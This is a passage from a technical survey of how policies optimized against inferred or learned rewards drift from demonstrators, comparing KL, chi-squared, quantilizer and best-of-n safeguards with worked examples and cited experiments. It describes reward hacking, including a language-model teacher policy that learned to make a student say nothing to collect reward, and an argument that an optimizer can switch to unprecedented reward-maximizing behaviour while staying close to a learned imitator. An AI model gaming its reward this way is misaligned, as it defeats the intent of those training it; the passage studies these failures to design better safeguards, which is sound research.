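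The D-REX condition depends on the largest error in any state, while this bound depends only on the variance of the error over the demonstrator's choices. However, chi-squared divergence grows very quickly for actions the demonstrator rarely takes. Always playing D has a KL divergence of 4.61 nats from the demonstrator, but a chi-squared divergence of 99. For tasks with many steps, the same derivation works with occupancy measures in place of action probabilities.

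### A rise and a fall in the four-action example

Suppose D is really worth 0, but the inferred reward still gives it 1.0 and is right about A, B and C. This error is easy to make because D appears in only about one of every 100 recordings. The demonstrator's true average is now 0.558, and the error has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The anchored policy doesn't change, because it depends only on the inferred reward.

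| β | Probability of D | Inferred gain | Change in error | Limit on that change | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.611 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0.152 | 0.048 | 0.092 | 0.661 |
| 0.15 | 9% | 0.190 | 0.080 | 0.125 | 0.668 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.246 | 0.173 | 0.204 | 0.631 |
| 0.05 | 64% | 0.360 | 0.634 | 0.637 | 0.284 |

At first, most of the probability A loses goes to B, which is a real improvement. D starts so low that even a large multiplier adds little. But between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1, B rises only from 71 to 74 percent while D doubles, so most of what A loses now goes to a worthless action. Once A has almost no probability left, D can grow only by taking probability from B.

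The true average peaks near β = 0.155, at 0.55 nats from the demonstrator. It falls below the demonstrator's average at about β = 0.078, or 1.45 nats. The inferred average keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show this decline.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that their covariance formula still gives the true gain when the optimized reward is wrong:

true gain = Cov_D(r, exp(r̂/β)/Z).

For large β, the true gain is approximately Cov_D(r, r̂)/β and the inferred gain is approximately Var_D(r̂)/β. In the example, the covariance is 0.0287 and the variance is 0.0330, so about 87 percent of the small inferred gain at large β is real. The real share drops to 68 percent at β = 0.2 and 30 percent at β = 0.1.

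The frequency-based reward log π_D from the first check has no useful distance because its covariance with the example's original rewards is negative (−0.003).

Errors matter more as the constraint weakens because they enter the policy through exp(e/β). D's error of 1 multiplies its odds by about 7 at β = 0.5 and by about 485 million at β = 0.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n independently trained reward models shrinks the resulting loss in proportion to 1/√n if the models are right on average. But rewards inferred from the same demonstrator can share its systematic mistakes, which averaging would not remove.

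### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, as in our earlier calculation with fat-tailed rewards, a policy can exploit such errors by making extremely high inferred rewards slightly more common. Its inferred reward can be arbitrarily high while it behaves almost exactly like the demonstrator and gets almost the same true reward. They point out that other kinds of policy also score highly, so training won't necessarily find one of this kind.

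They also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. The four-action example shows that light tails without independence are not enough to prevent the true reward from falling. The error there is bounded, so its tail is as light as possible, but it depends on the true reward because it occurs on the worst action.

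Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for language. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were roughly normally distributed. The researchers then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If a policy used the highest-scoring sequence they found for 1 percent of its responses, it would be about 13 nats from the chatbot and gain less than 0.03 in inferred reward. This suggests that the models' errors are light-tailed, although the test measured the tails of the rewards, not of the errors.

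A chi-squared limit bounds the rise in average error whenever the error's variance is finite, even if its tail is heavy. If an error exceeds t with probability exp(−√t), its variance is 20, so a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 lets its average rise by at most √0.2, or about 0.45. Under a KL limit of 0.01 nats, the average could rise by about 100, as we calculated earlier for rewards with the same tail.

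### Chi-squared constraints

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show that no method can avoid a loss of this kind. Suppose the inferred reward has a mean squared error of ε² under the reference policy, and compare the learner with a policy whose coverage coefficient, 1 + χ², is C. For any C of at least 16 that some policy can reach, and any method that works from samples and their inferred rewards, there are cases where the method falls short of such a policy by at least

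¼ · √(C · ε²).

In the example, ε² is 0.01 and C is 100 for a policy that always plays D, so the unavoidable worst-case shortfall is 0.25. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* also gives a sampling method, based on a chi-squared penalty, that matches this limit up to constants. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves an upper limit of similar form for training on preference data with a chi-squared penalty.

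CQL's penalty, averaged over the policy's choices, is β times the chi-squared divergence, so a rare action's probability grows linearly with its inferred reward instead of exponentially, as it does under the KL penalty. At β = 0.0475, the policy in the example plays B 95 percent of the time and D 5 percent, for an inferred average reward of 0.81 and a true average of 0.758. The KL penalty at β = 0.1 gives about the same inferred average, but the policy plays D 18 percent of the time and its true average is 0.631.

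The same inequality, applied to the true reward, also limits the gain to the standard deviation of the demonstrator's true rewards times √χ². In the example, this limit is 0.19 at a divergence of 1.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee for tasks with many steps. Let ρ be the correlation between the inferred and true rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and inferred rewards there. If ρ is positive, then

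true gain/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [inferred gain/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. The bound follows from splitting the inferred reward into a multiple of the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, then applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the remainder. In the example, ρ is 0.85, which looks reassuring even though the action with the highest inferred reward is worthless. At β = 0.2, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.076, and the actual gain is 0.103.

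Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated tasks, each with a plausible but flawed reward. In traffic control, the flawed reward was average speed, which an unconstrained policy raised by blocking on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. The table shows true returns, in thousands for traffic and glucose. The chatbot's "true" reward came from a larger reward model.

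| Task | Reference policy | No constraint | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

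Without a constraint, every policy did worse than its reference. In glucose control, a KL penalty on actions failed because giving slightly less insulin at each step changes the actions little but eventually leads to very different glucose levels. Applying the KL penalty to visited states and actions instead solved most of that problem, reaching −48.9, close to the chi-squared result. The researchers chose each constraint's strength by true return and trained online, so these are favorable conditions.

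### Quantilizers and best-of-n

Another safeguard limits directly how much more likely any action can become. A quantilizer, a design that Taylor studied in 2016, ranks the demonstrator's choices by inferred reward and samples from the top fraction q. No action's probability can then rise by more than a factor of 1/q. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative,

E_π[c] = Σ_a π_D(a) · (π(a)/π_D(a)) · c(a) ≤ E_D[c]/q.

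A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most ten times the demonstrator's expected harm, however wrong the inferred reward is. It uses the inferred reward only to rank choices, so raising D's inferred reward from 1 to a million would change nothing. Its true reward is at most the demonstrator's average true reward over the best fraction q of the demonstrator's choices. If D's true reward were 1.0, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would earn at most 0.82.

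The bound applies to whatever the quantilizer ranks. If it ranks single actions with q = 0.5 in each of 20 steps, a run can become up to 2^20 (about a million) times as likely. Ranking whole runs avoids this compounding but requires comparing many complete runs.

Best-of-n sampling limits the increase to a factor of n. The next table compares the safeguards in the example where D is worth 0.

| Safeguard | Best setting | Probability of D | True average | Worse than the demonstrator |
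|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β = 0.155 | 9% | 0.668 | β below 0.078 |
| Best-of-n | n = 7 | 7% | 0.723 | n of 36 or more |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.0475 | 5% | 0.758 | β below 0.0036 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.31 | 3% | 0.774 | q below 0.033 |

The KL penalty has the lowest peak and the narrowest margin. Halving its β from the best value makes the policy worse than the demonstrator, while the chi-squared penalty's β can fall by a factor of 13 before that happens. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, chi-squared penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths. However, this ranking depends on the error being on a rare action. If the learner overrated A enough to rank it first, all four safeguards would let the policy play A almost all the time, because A is already common.

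The smoothed version of best-of-n, introduced earlier, limits the distance even when n is very large. If inferred rewards run from 0 to R, Aminian and colleagues prove that the divergence from the reference is at most

log[n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−R/β))].

With R = 1 and β = 0.5, the KL divergence from the demonstrator never exceeds 2 nats, while ordinary best-of-1,000 can reach 5.9. But smoothing sometimes picks a worse sample even when the inferred reward is right.

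Aminian and colleagues tested ordinary and smoothed best-of-n on a 1-billion-parameter language model, with another model judging the responses. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and smoothing reduced the decline. In their analysis, ordinary best-of-n is preferable when the reward is accurate.

### When the reference policy is a learned copy

All of these limits measure distance from the reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to a learned imitator and still do things the demonstrator would never do. Training penalizes an imitator for giving too little probability to what the demonstrator does, but penalizes it much less for giving some probability to things the demonstrator never does, especially in unfamiliar situations.

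Suppose the clone in the four-action example gives a 0.1 percent probability to a fifth action that the demonstrator never takes. If that action's inferred reward is 2 but its true reward is 0, the anchored policy at β = 0.2 takes it 46 percent of the time. This policy has a finite divergence from the clone but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator. Checking the inferred reward on the demonstrator's recordings would not reveal the error, because the fifth action never appears in them.

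Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. The data cannot rule out the explanation "behave as usual until now, then maximize the reward" in a situation that has never occurred before. The imitator must therefore give this behavior some probability, and an optimizer can switch to it with a one-time increase in KL divergence. The size of that increase depends on how long it takes to describe the reward and the new situation, not directly on the amount of training data. More data help only by making simple unprecedented situations rarer, and this happens extremely slowly.

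Real imitators are not ideal in this sense, so the researchers ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A policy played a teacher in a chat and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL budget for the conversation was 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none because the base model readily continues a pattern. A language model judge rated the base model's conversations better than the 10-nat policy's in 85 percent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89 percent.

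The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. If the plausible models include the true one, a KL budget measured from this imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. But nobody yet has a practical way to compute the imitator, and it may ask for help often.

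### Measured over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provided the classic measurements. A language model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward and labeled pairs of responses. Smaller models learned a reward from these labels, and the researchers optimized a policy for the learned reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain followed

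- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-n, this curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that value, which means four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed noise would reduce the true gain by a constant fraction, so the true reward would keep rising with the inferred one. The measured fall therefore suggests that the errors are worse among high-scoring responses. In their reinforcement learning runs, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier, and did not produce a higher true reward at the same distance, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

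*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n accuracy on grade-school math problems rose and then fell as n grew. Accuracy did not fall this way with their chi-squared method.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak true gain depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M. A formula proportional to log M fitted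 almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The pattern held when about a third of the labels were wrong.

Aouad and colleagues explain this with a model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. If p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt and K is the KL budget, they prove that

true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

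Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further from the demonstrator cannot raise the ceiling, because the data contain too little information to choose better responses. The useful distance therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data-limited ceiling by only 37 percent.

All these curves come from rewards learned from comparisons, which directly show that some responses are worse than others. A policy trained on a reward inferred from demonstrations alone could peak much closer to the demonstrator, or never improve on it.

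### Making the inferred reward conservative

Offline inverse reinforcement learning can also address the error during reward inference by assigning lower rewards or values where data are scarce. CLARE lowers the rewards themselves, using a learned model of the environment. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) instead lowers the values. It alternates between using CQL to estimate action values under the current reward, while keeping the values of unrecorded actions low, and adjusting the reward to fit those values.

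Park's theory assumes a demonstrator that is optimal apart from Boltzmann noise, and concludes that the demonstrator has the highest possible return under the final reward. By the first check, exactly optimizing such a reward leaves no room for improvement. The experiments used one or ten runs from expert demonstrators on four simulated robots, so they do not show how well the method works with a suboptimal demonstrator. Park also trained the final policies in the simulator, where they could try actions missing from the recordings.

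Conservatism can still help when there is real information about the inferred reward's errors. With 100 recordings, for example, the pessimistic scores from the previous section rank B above D, so weakening the constraint moves the policy to B. Its true average reaches 0.8 and doesn't fall afterward. The same scores would also keep the policy at 0.8 if D were really worth 1.0.

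## Which of the demonstrator's mistakes survive

Even when the inferred reward is exactly right, a policy kept close to the demonstrator can repeat some of the demonstrator's mistakes, because the penalty on distance favors whatever the demonstrator does often. How much the penalty must weaken before the policy drops a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses and how much more often the demonstrator makes it than takes the better action.

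### The reversal threshold

Suppose the demonstrator takes A more often than B, although B has the higher reward. By the odds formula, the anchored policy prefers B only if

π_D(B)/π_D(A) · exp((r(B) − r(A))/β) > 1.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β < (r(B) − r(A)) / log(π_D(A)/π_D(B)).

This formula gives the thresholds we used earlier for the four-action example, 0.43 for B to overtake A and 0.059 for D to overtake B. D overtakes A below 0.5/log 60 = 0.12. D has a larger reward advantage over A than B has, but it needs a much weaker constraint to overtake A because the demonstrator so rarely chooses it.

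Each time the demonstrator's probability of taking the better action falls tenfold, that action needs an extra 2.3β of reward to overtake the habitual one. At β = 0.2 that is 0.46, more than half the range of rewards in the example. Mistakes are therefore hardest to correct when the demonstrator makes them often and rarely takes the better action. Mistakes that lose little reward also persist as β falls, and their small losses can add up over many choices. At γ = 0.99, a habit that loses 0.02 per step loses up to 2 over a run. If the demonstrator follows that habit nine times out of ten, the policy will favor the better action only when β is below 0.009.

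*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition and checks it in a small experiment. One group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the trained policy will switch from the more common group to the higher-reward group as β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy gave more probability to the common group at β = 0.15 and to the higher-reward group at β = 0.10.

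Overtaking a habit doesn't eliminate it. For the policy to take B nineteen times as often as A, β has to fall to 0.082.

Using a different penalty changes the thresholds. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, carries the reference policy's preferences into the result. But the strength of this effect varies a good deal. The table gives the β below which each reversal happens in the example. The middle column uses KL(π_D ‖ π), which mainly penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to the demonstrator's actions.

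| Reversal | KL(π ‖ π_D) | KL(π_D ‖ π) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| D over A | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.051 |
| D over B | 0.059 | 0.24 | 0.0021 |

The scales of β differ between columns, so it is more useful to compare values within a column. Getting from the first reversal to the last takes a constraint 7 times weaker under the usual KL penalty, 2 times weaker under KL(π_D ‖ π), and 89 times weaker under chi-squared. The chi-squared penalty was the safer of the two we compared when D was worthless but didn't appear so, and this wide range is its drawback when D really is the best action. KL(π_D ‖ π) has the opposite problem, because at β = 0.24 it already gives D 35 percent of the probability, against 5 percent under the usual penalty, so an error about D would do far more damage.

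GX-Chen and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. Their method counts outputs above a reward threshold as good and finds the most common one. It then sets the reward of every other good output so that the optimized policy makes all the good outputs equally likely. With a threshold of 0.8 and β = 0.2, the policy in the example takes B and D 41 percent of the time each and earns 0.823, up from 0.720. If D were really worth 0, the same policy would earn 0.417, below the demonstrator's 0.558.

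Periodically re-centering the anchor on the current policy can also get a user below a threshold. In theory this is the same as lowering β, and the learned reward behaved that way in the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). But the true reward was significantly higher with re-centering than with a lower β. The theory describes only the final optimum, so it can't explain this difference, which probably comes from how training reaches that optimum.

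### Random, systematic, shared and omitted

A demonstrator's mistakes can be random, varying from one occasion to the next, or systematic, repeated out of habit. When several people supply the recordings, it matters whether only one of them makes a systematic mistake or all of them do. An omission is a good action that none of them ever demonstrates.

A constraint that keeps the policy's actions close to the demonstrators' depends only on how often each action appears in the pooled recordings. If one of five operators always takes a detour, the detour appears in 20 percent of the recordings, and the policy can drop it as easily as a random slip of the same frequency. If all five take it, the better route hardly appears, so the detour is hard to drop. The same is true of any systematic mistake when there is only one demonstrator.

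The next table shows how often the policy still makes a mistake that lowers the reward by 0.5, when the reward is correct and there is one better alternative. The last column shows the same for a policy that uses no reward and always takes the demonstrators' most common action.

| Mistake | In the recordings | KL, β = 0.2 | Chi-squared, β = 0.2 | Best of 10 | Support, 5% cutoff | Most common action |
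|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Habit of one demonstrator in five | 20% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared habit | 90% | 42% | 79% | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Shared habit, rarely broken | 99% | 89% | 98% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Omission | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every method removes the slip. Only the support constraint fully removes the 90 percent habit, so it suits data where Singh and colleagues found good moves hidden among many aimless ones. It fails on the 99 percent habit because the better action falls below its cutoff. These figures are also favorable, because a learner that infers the reward from action frequencies mistakes a shared habit for an aim, and optimization then strengthens the habit.

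For continuous actions, a penalty on squared distance from the demonstrator's actions removes random variation but keeps part of any consistent offset. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) proves that when each behavior in the data follows a normal distribution, the cloned policy's mean is a weighted sum of the behaviors' means, with more weight on the common ones. Suppose a driver keeps 30 centimeters left of the best line on average. If the reward falls with squared distance from that line and the penalty has the same weight, the optimized policy always drives 15 centimeters left of the line.

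Slowness is a well-known shared mistake in robotics. According to *DemoSpeedup* (2025), even operators with more than 100 hours of practice can't move a remote-controlled arm as fluently as their own hands, and cloned policies are slow as a result. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) finds, across several tasks and types of network, that cloned policies also reproduce the short pauses demonstrators make before difficult maneuvers. Filtering out the pauses took careful tuning and could make the robot less precise. Because they come at critical moments, some of the pauses may be useful caution, which a filter that removes them all would also remove.

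The usual remedy for an omission is to change the recordings. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) gave operators automatic routines for motions that are hard to perform by remote control, such as turning a wrist joint through several full revolutions. The operators triggered the routines during their demonstrations, and the policy learned to trigger them too. On a real unscrewing task, the success rate rose from 38 to 67 percent.

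### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Removing random mistakes can be enough to beat every demonstrator. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. The models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. They received no reward and saw only the text of the moves, not the board. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

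The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 outperformed those players only at low sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move with the probability it learned from its training data. Lower temperatures favor the more likely moves, and near zero the model always plays the most likely one. At a temperature of 0.001, both models reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them at all.

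A model that copies its data perfectly plays like a player drawn at random from the pool, so its average reward equals the players' average and can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the move that the most players would choose. If players blunder in different ways, few choose any one blunder, so the model favors the sound move. Like sharpening under a frequency-based reward, this fails when the most common choice is a mistake, as A is in the four-action example.

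Stockfish's evaluations fit this account. In games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning only from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. Much of the gain came from relatively few positions, where a blunder would have greatly reduced the chance of winning. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent, so it still usually played a different move from the engine's.

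Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 agreed with one another more than weaker players did, and errors that players share don't cancel. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets and leaves out most middle-game positions, which rarely occur twice. The two successful models reached about the same rating despite their different data, so the limits of a small network that plays without seeing the board may also explain part of the failure. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that the effect only removes errors and gives no evidence of new solutions beyond those of human experts.

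### Selection and generalization

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this first route denoising and add two others, selection and generalization. They tested all three by training a language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about the facts of a fictional world of people and places.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but close to 20 percent at a temperature of 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones. If 30 of those 80 shared a misconception, the model would repeat it at a temperature of zero.

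Selection can succeed even then, provided that people mostly write about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that an imitator can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r_a(x) is expert a's average reward on question x and g(a|x) is the share of the data on x that comes from a. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly and 10 percent of questions about codes, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right half the time. If each writes 90 percent of the text on their own subject, an imitator is right 82 percent of the time without any voting. If they write equally about both subjects, it is right 50 percent of the time. In the experiments, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts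 and they kept to their own fields.

An anchor does little harm to selection, since the good answer is already common in the situations where it matters. Generalization produces answers that no expert gave, and it is the only one of the three routes that can repair an omission. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required combining one expert's fact with another's. The model got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing strategies, and more than 60 percent when it wrote out the intermediate step. Generalization also depends on the type of anchor. A rule that allows only recorded actions would forbid the new answers, while a KL penalty measured from a learned copy permits them if the copy generalizes well enough to give them some probability.

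### Human errors in trained systems

A vote that removes noise can also magnify a small bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured this effect in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or happy. Exactly half of the groups were sad, but people called 53 percent of all the groups sad. A neural network trained on these 5,000 judgments called 65 percent of new groups sad.

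The network was slightly more accurate than the people, at 66 percent against 63, so it had removed some of their random errors. To find out why the bias grew, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on sets of artificial labels, each 53 percent sad. When the labels were otherwise correct, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. When they were otherwise random, it labeled every group sad. With no other information, "sad" is always the more likely label, so a system that picks the more likely label picks "sad" every time. The network was a classifier with no reward and no explicit anchor, so this case shows that a reference policy can contain an amplified bias before any optimization begins.

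Reward learning can suffer in the same way when biased answers outnumber correct ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) trained reward models on questions with three biased human answers and one unbiased one. When the same level of human rationality was assumed for every question, the models identified the correct answer about 1.7 percent of the time on one dataset, whatever the level. Estimating the level separately for each question raised this to 67.6 percent.

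Language models repeat programmers' errors too. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4, to complete code where people had once introduced bugs. On average the models produced about as many buggy completions as correct ones, and 44 percent of their bugs were identical to the historical ones. Existing post-processing methods made the outputs more consistent but did not significantly reduce the errors, as we would expect if the errors were systematic. The models may have memorized some of the buggy code, which would also be a form of copying.

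Fine-tuning on new data may not remove such a bias if the pretrained model stays the same. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two language models with different patterns of cognitive bias and fine-tuned each on the other's instruction data. Across 32 biases, the resulting models' patterns were more similar to those of models with the same pretraining than to those of models with the same instruction data. Most of the main experiment used a fine-tuning method that restricts changes to the model's weights, which could favor this result, but fully fine-tuned versions of two other models showed the same pattern.

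None of those studies varied an anchor. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared driving policies trained in a simulator with and without one. All the policies received a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The anchored policies also had a KL(π_D ‖ π) penalty, where π_D is a clone of human drivers. The table shows results among recorded human traffic.

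| | No anchor | Clone of 30 minutes of driving | Clone of 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Reached the goal with neither a collision nor leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

The anchored policies substantially outperformed their own clones, so training corrected some of the clones' mistakes. They also kept a more human pace, taking 64 steps on average to finish a drive, compared with 38 without the anchor. The training reward was discounted, so arriving later earned less, and by that measure the slowness is an inherited mistake. Removing the anchor got rid of the slowness but tripled the rate of at-fault collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues regard the human pace as a benefit, and anyone who cares about road safety would probably agree.

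The anchor roughly doubled how often the car left the road. When the clone had only 30 minutes of data, this canceled almost all of the benefit from fewer collisions. Human drivers seldom leave the road, so the policy more likely picked up this mistake from the clone's own copying errors than from the drivers' habits.

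## Checking where a measured gain came from

The chess models outplayed their demonstrators without any reward, mostly by blundering less. A policy trained on an inferred reward can also beat its demonstrator for reasons unrelated to that reward. In offline reinforcement learning, policies have done this even when trained on deliberately wrong rewards, and some language models have improved under random ones. To find out what the inferred reward contributed, we need to compare the policy with others trained in the same way but without that reward.

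### Good policies from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards. They used 15 D4RL datasets of simulated walking robots and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They tested CQL, IQL, two methods with proven pessimism guarantees (ATAC and PSPI), and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a target return. The table shows D4RL scores for ATAC.

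| Recordings | Average recording | Clone | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
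| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first four rows, every wrong reward produced a policy better than both the recordings and their clone. On the first two datasets, the wrong rewards beat the true one. On the HalfCheetah data, they gave no real improvement over the clone, and on the medium-expert set they did much worse. The true reward also mattered on the medium-replay data, which came from many different policies.

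The effect depended on the algorithm too. On the medium Walker2d data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but only 2.0 when every reward was zero, far below the clone. The decision transformer scored about the same with each version of the reward. On a Meta-World task of inserting a peg, the clone succeeded 58 percent of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with the true reward and 92 percent with the negated one. But on a task of picking objects from a bin, the clone succeeded 72 percent of the time, more often than ATAC did with any version of the reward.

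Two details of the method make the wrong rewards look somewhat better than they would in practice. Li and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings separately for each dataset and reward, using true performance, although they then reported results from new training runs. When the robot fell in a Hopper or Walker2d recording, they also removed the final step, but only from the data with wrong rewards. This removal gives a pessimistic learner information about falling, because the data then contain no falls.

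To check the effect of removing the steps, they also trained on the true reward with the same steps missing. ATAC's score on the medium Hopper data hardly changed, at 88.1. CQL's fell from 85.0 to 46.3, below the 55.0 it scored with zero rewards. Comparing 85.0 with 55.0 would suggest that the true reward raised CQL's score by 30 points, but the difference in data could account for the whole gap.

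### Why staying within the data can be enough

Li and colleagues explain these results by a combination of pessimism and how people collect data. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to whatever the recordings don't cover, so it chooses actions that keep it in situations they do cover for the rest of the run. They call this tendency a survival instinct, and it improves true performance if the longest recordings are also the good ones.

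The Hopper data fit this description. The robot has one leg, and a recording ends when it falls. The true reward includes a point for every step it stays up, so longer recordings usually have higher scores. The medium recordings lasted 457 steps on average, while ATAC trained with all rewards set to zero stayed up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed. HalfCheetah recordings always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality.

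A small grid world illustrates the mechanism. An agent has 20 steps to find a key while avoiding lava. It receives 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for any other action. The data consist of 100 identical recordings of the best route and 400 identical recordings of a route into the lava. A recording stops when the agent touches lava. If the agent reaches the key, it can stay there, so the recording continues for all 20 steps.

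The clone takes the most common action in each state, so it walks into the lava and earns −1.19. The pessimistic method works backward from step 20. It subtracts a penalty from each action's value, larger for actions with fewer examples, and gives any action without examples a value below the worst possible return. No recording continues after the lava, so the lava gets this low value, which lowers the value of the steps leading to it. The route to the key has examples all the way to step 20, so only the small penalties reduce its value.

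With zero rewards, the route to the key is therefore better. With negated rewards, touching lava gives a reward of 1 and reaching the key gives −1, but the low value after the lava outweighs this difference. The method achieved the best possible return, 0.92, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones.

In general, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

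maximize Ĵ(π) subject to E_π[Σ_t γ^t · c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ 0,

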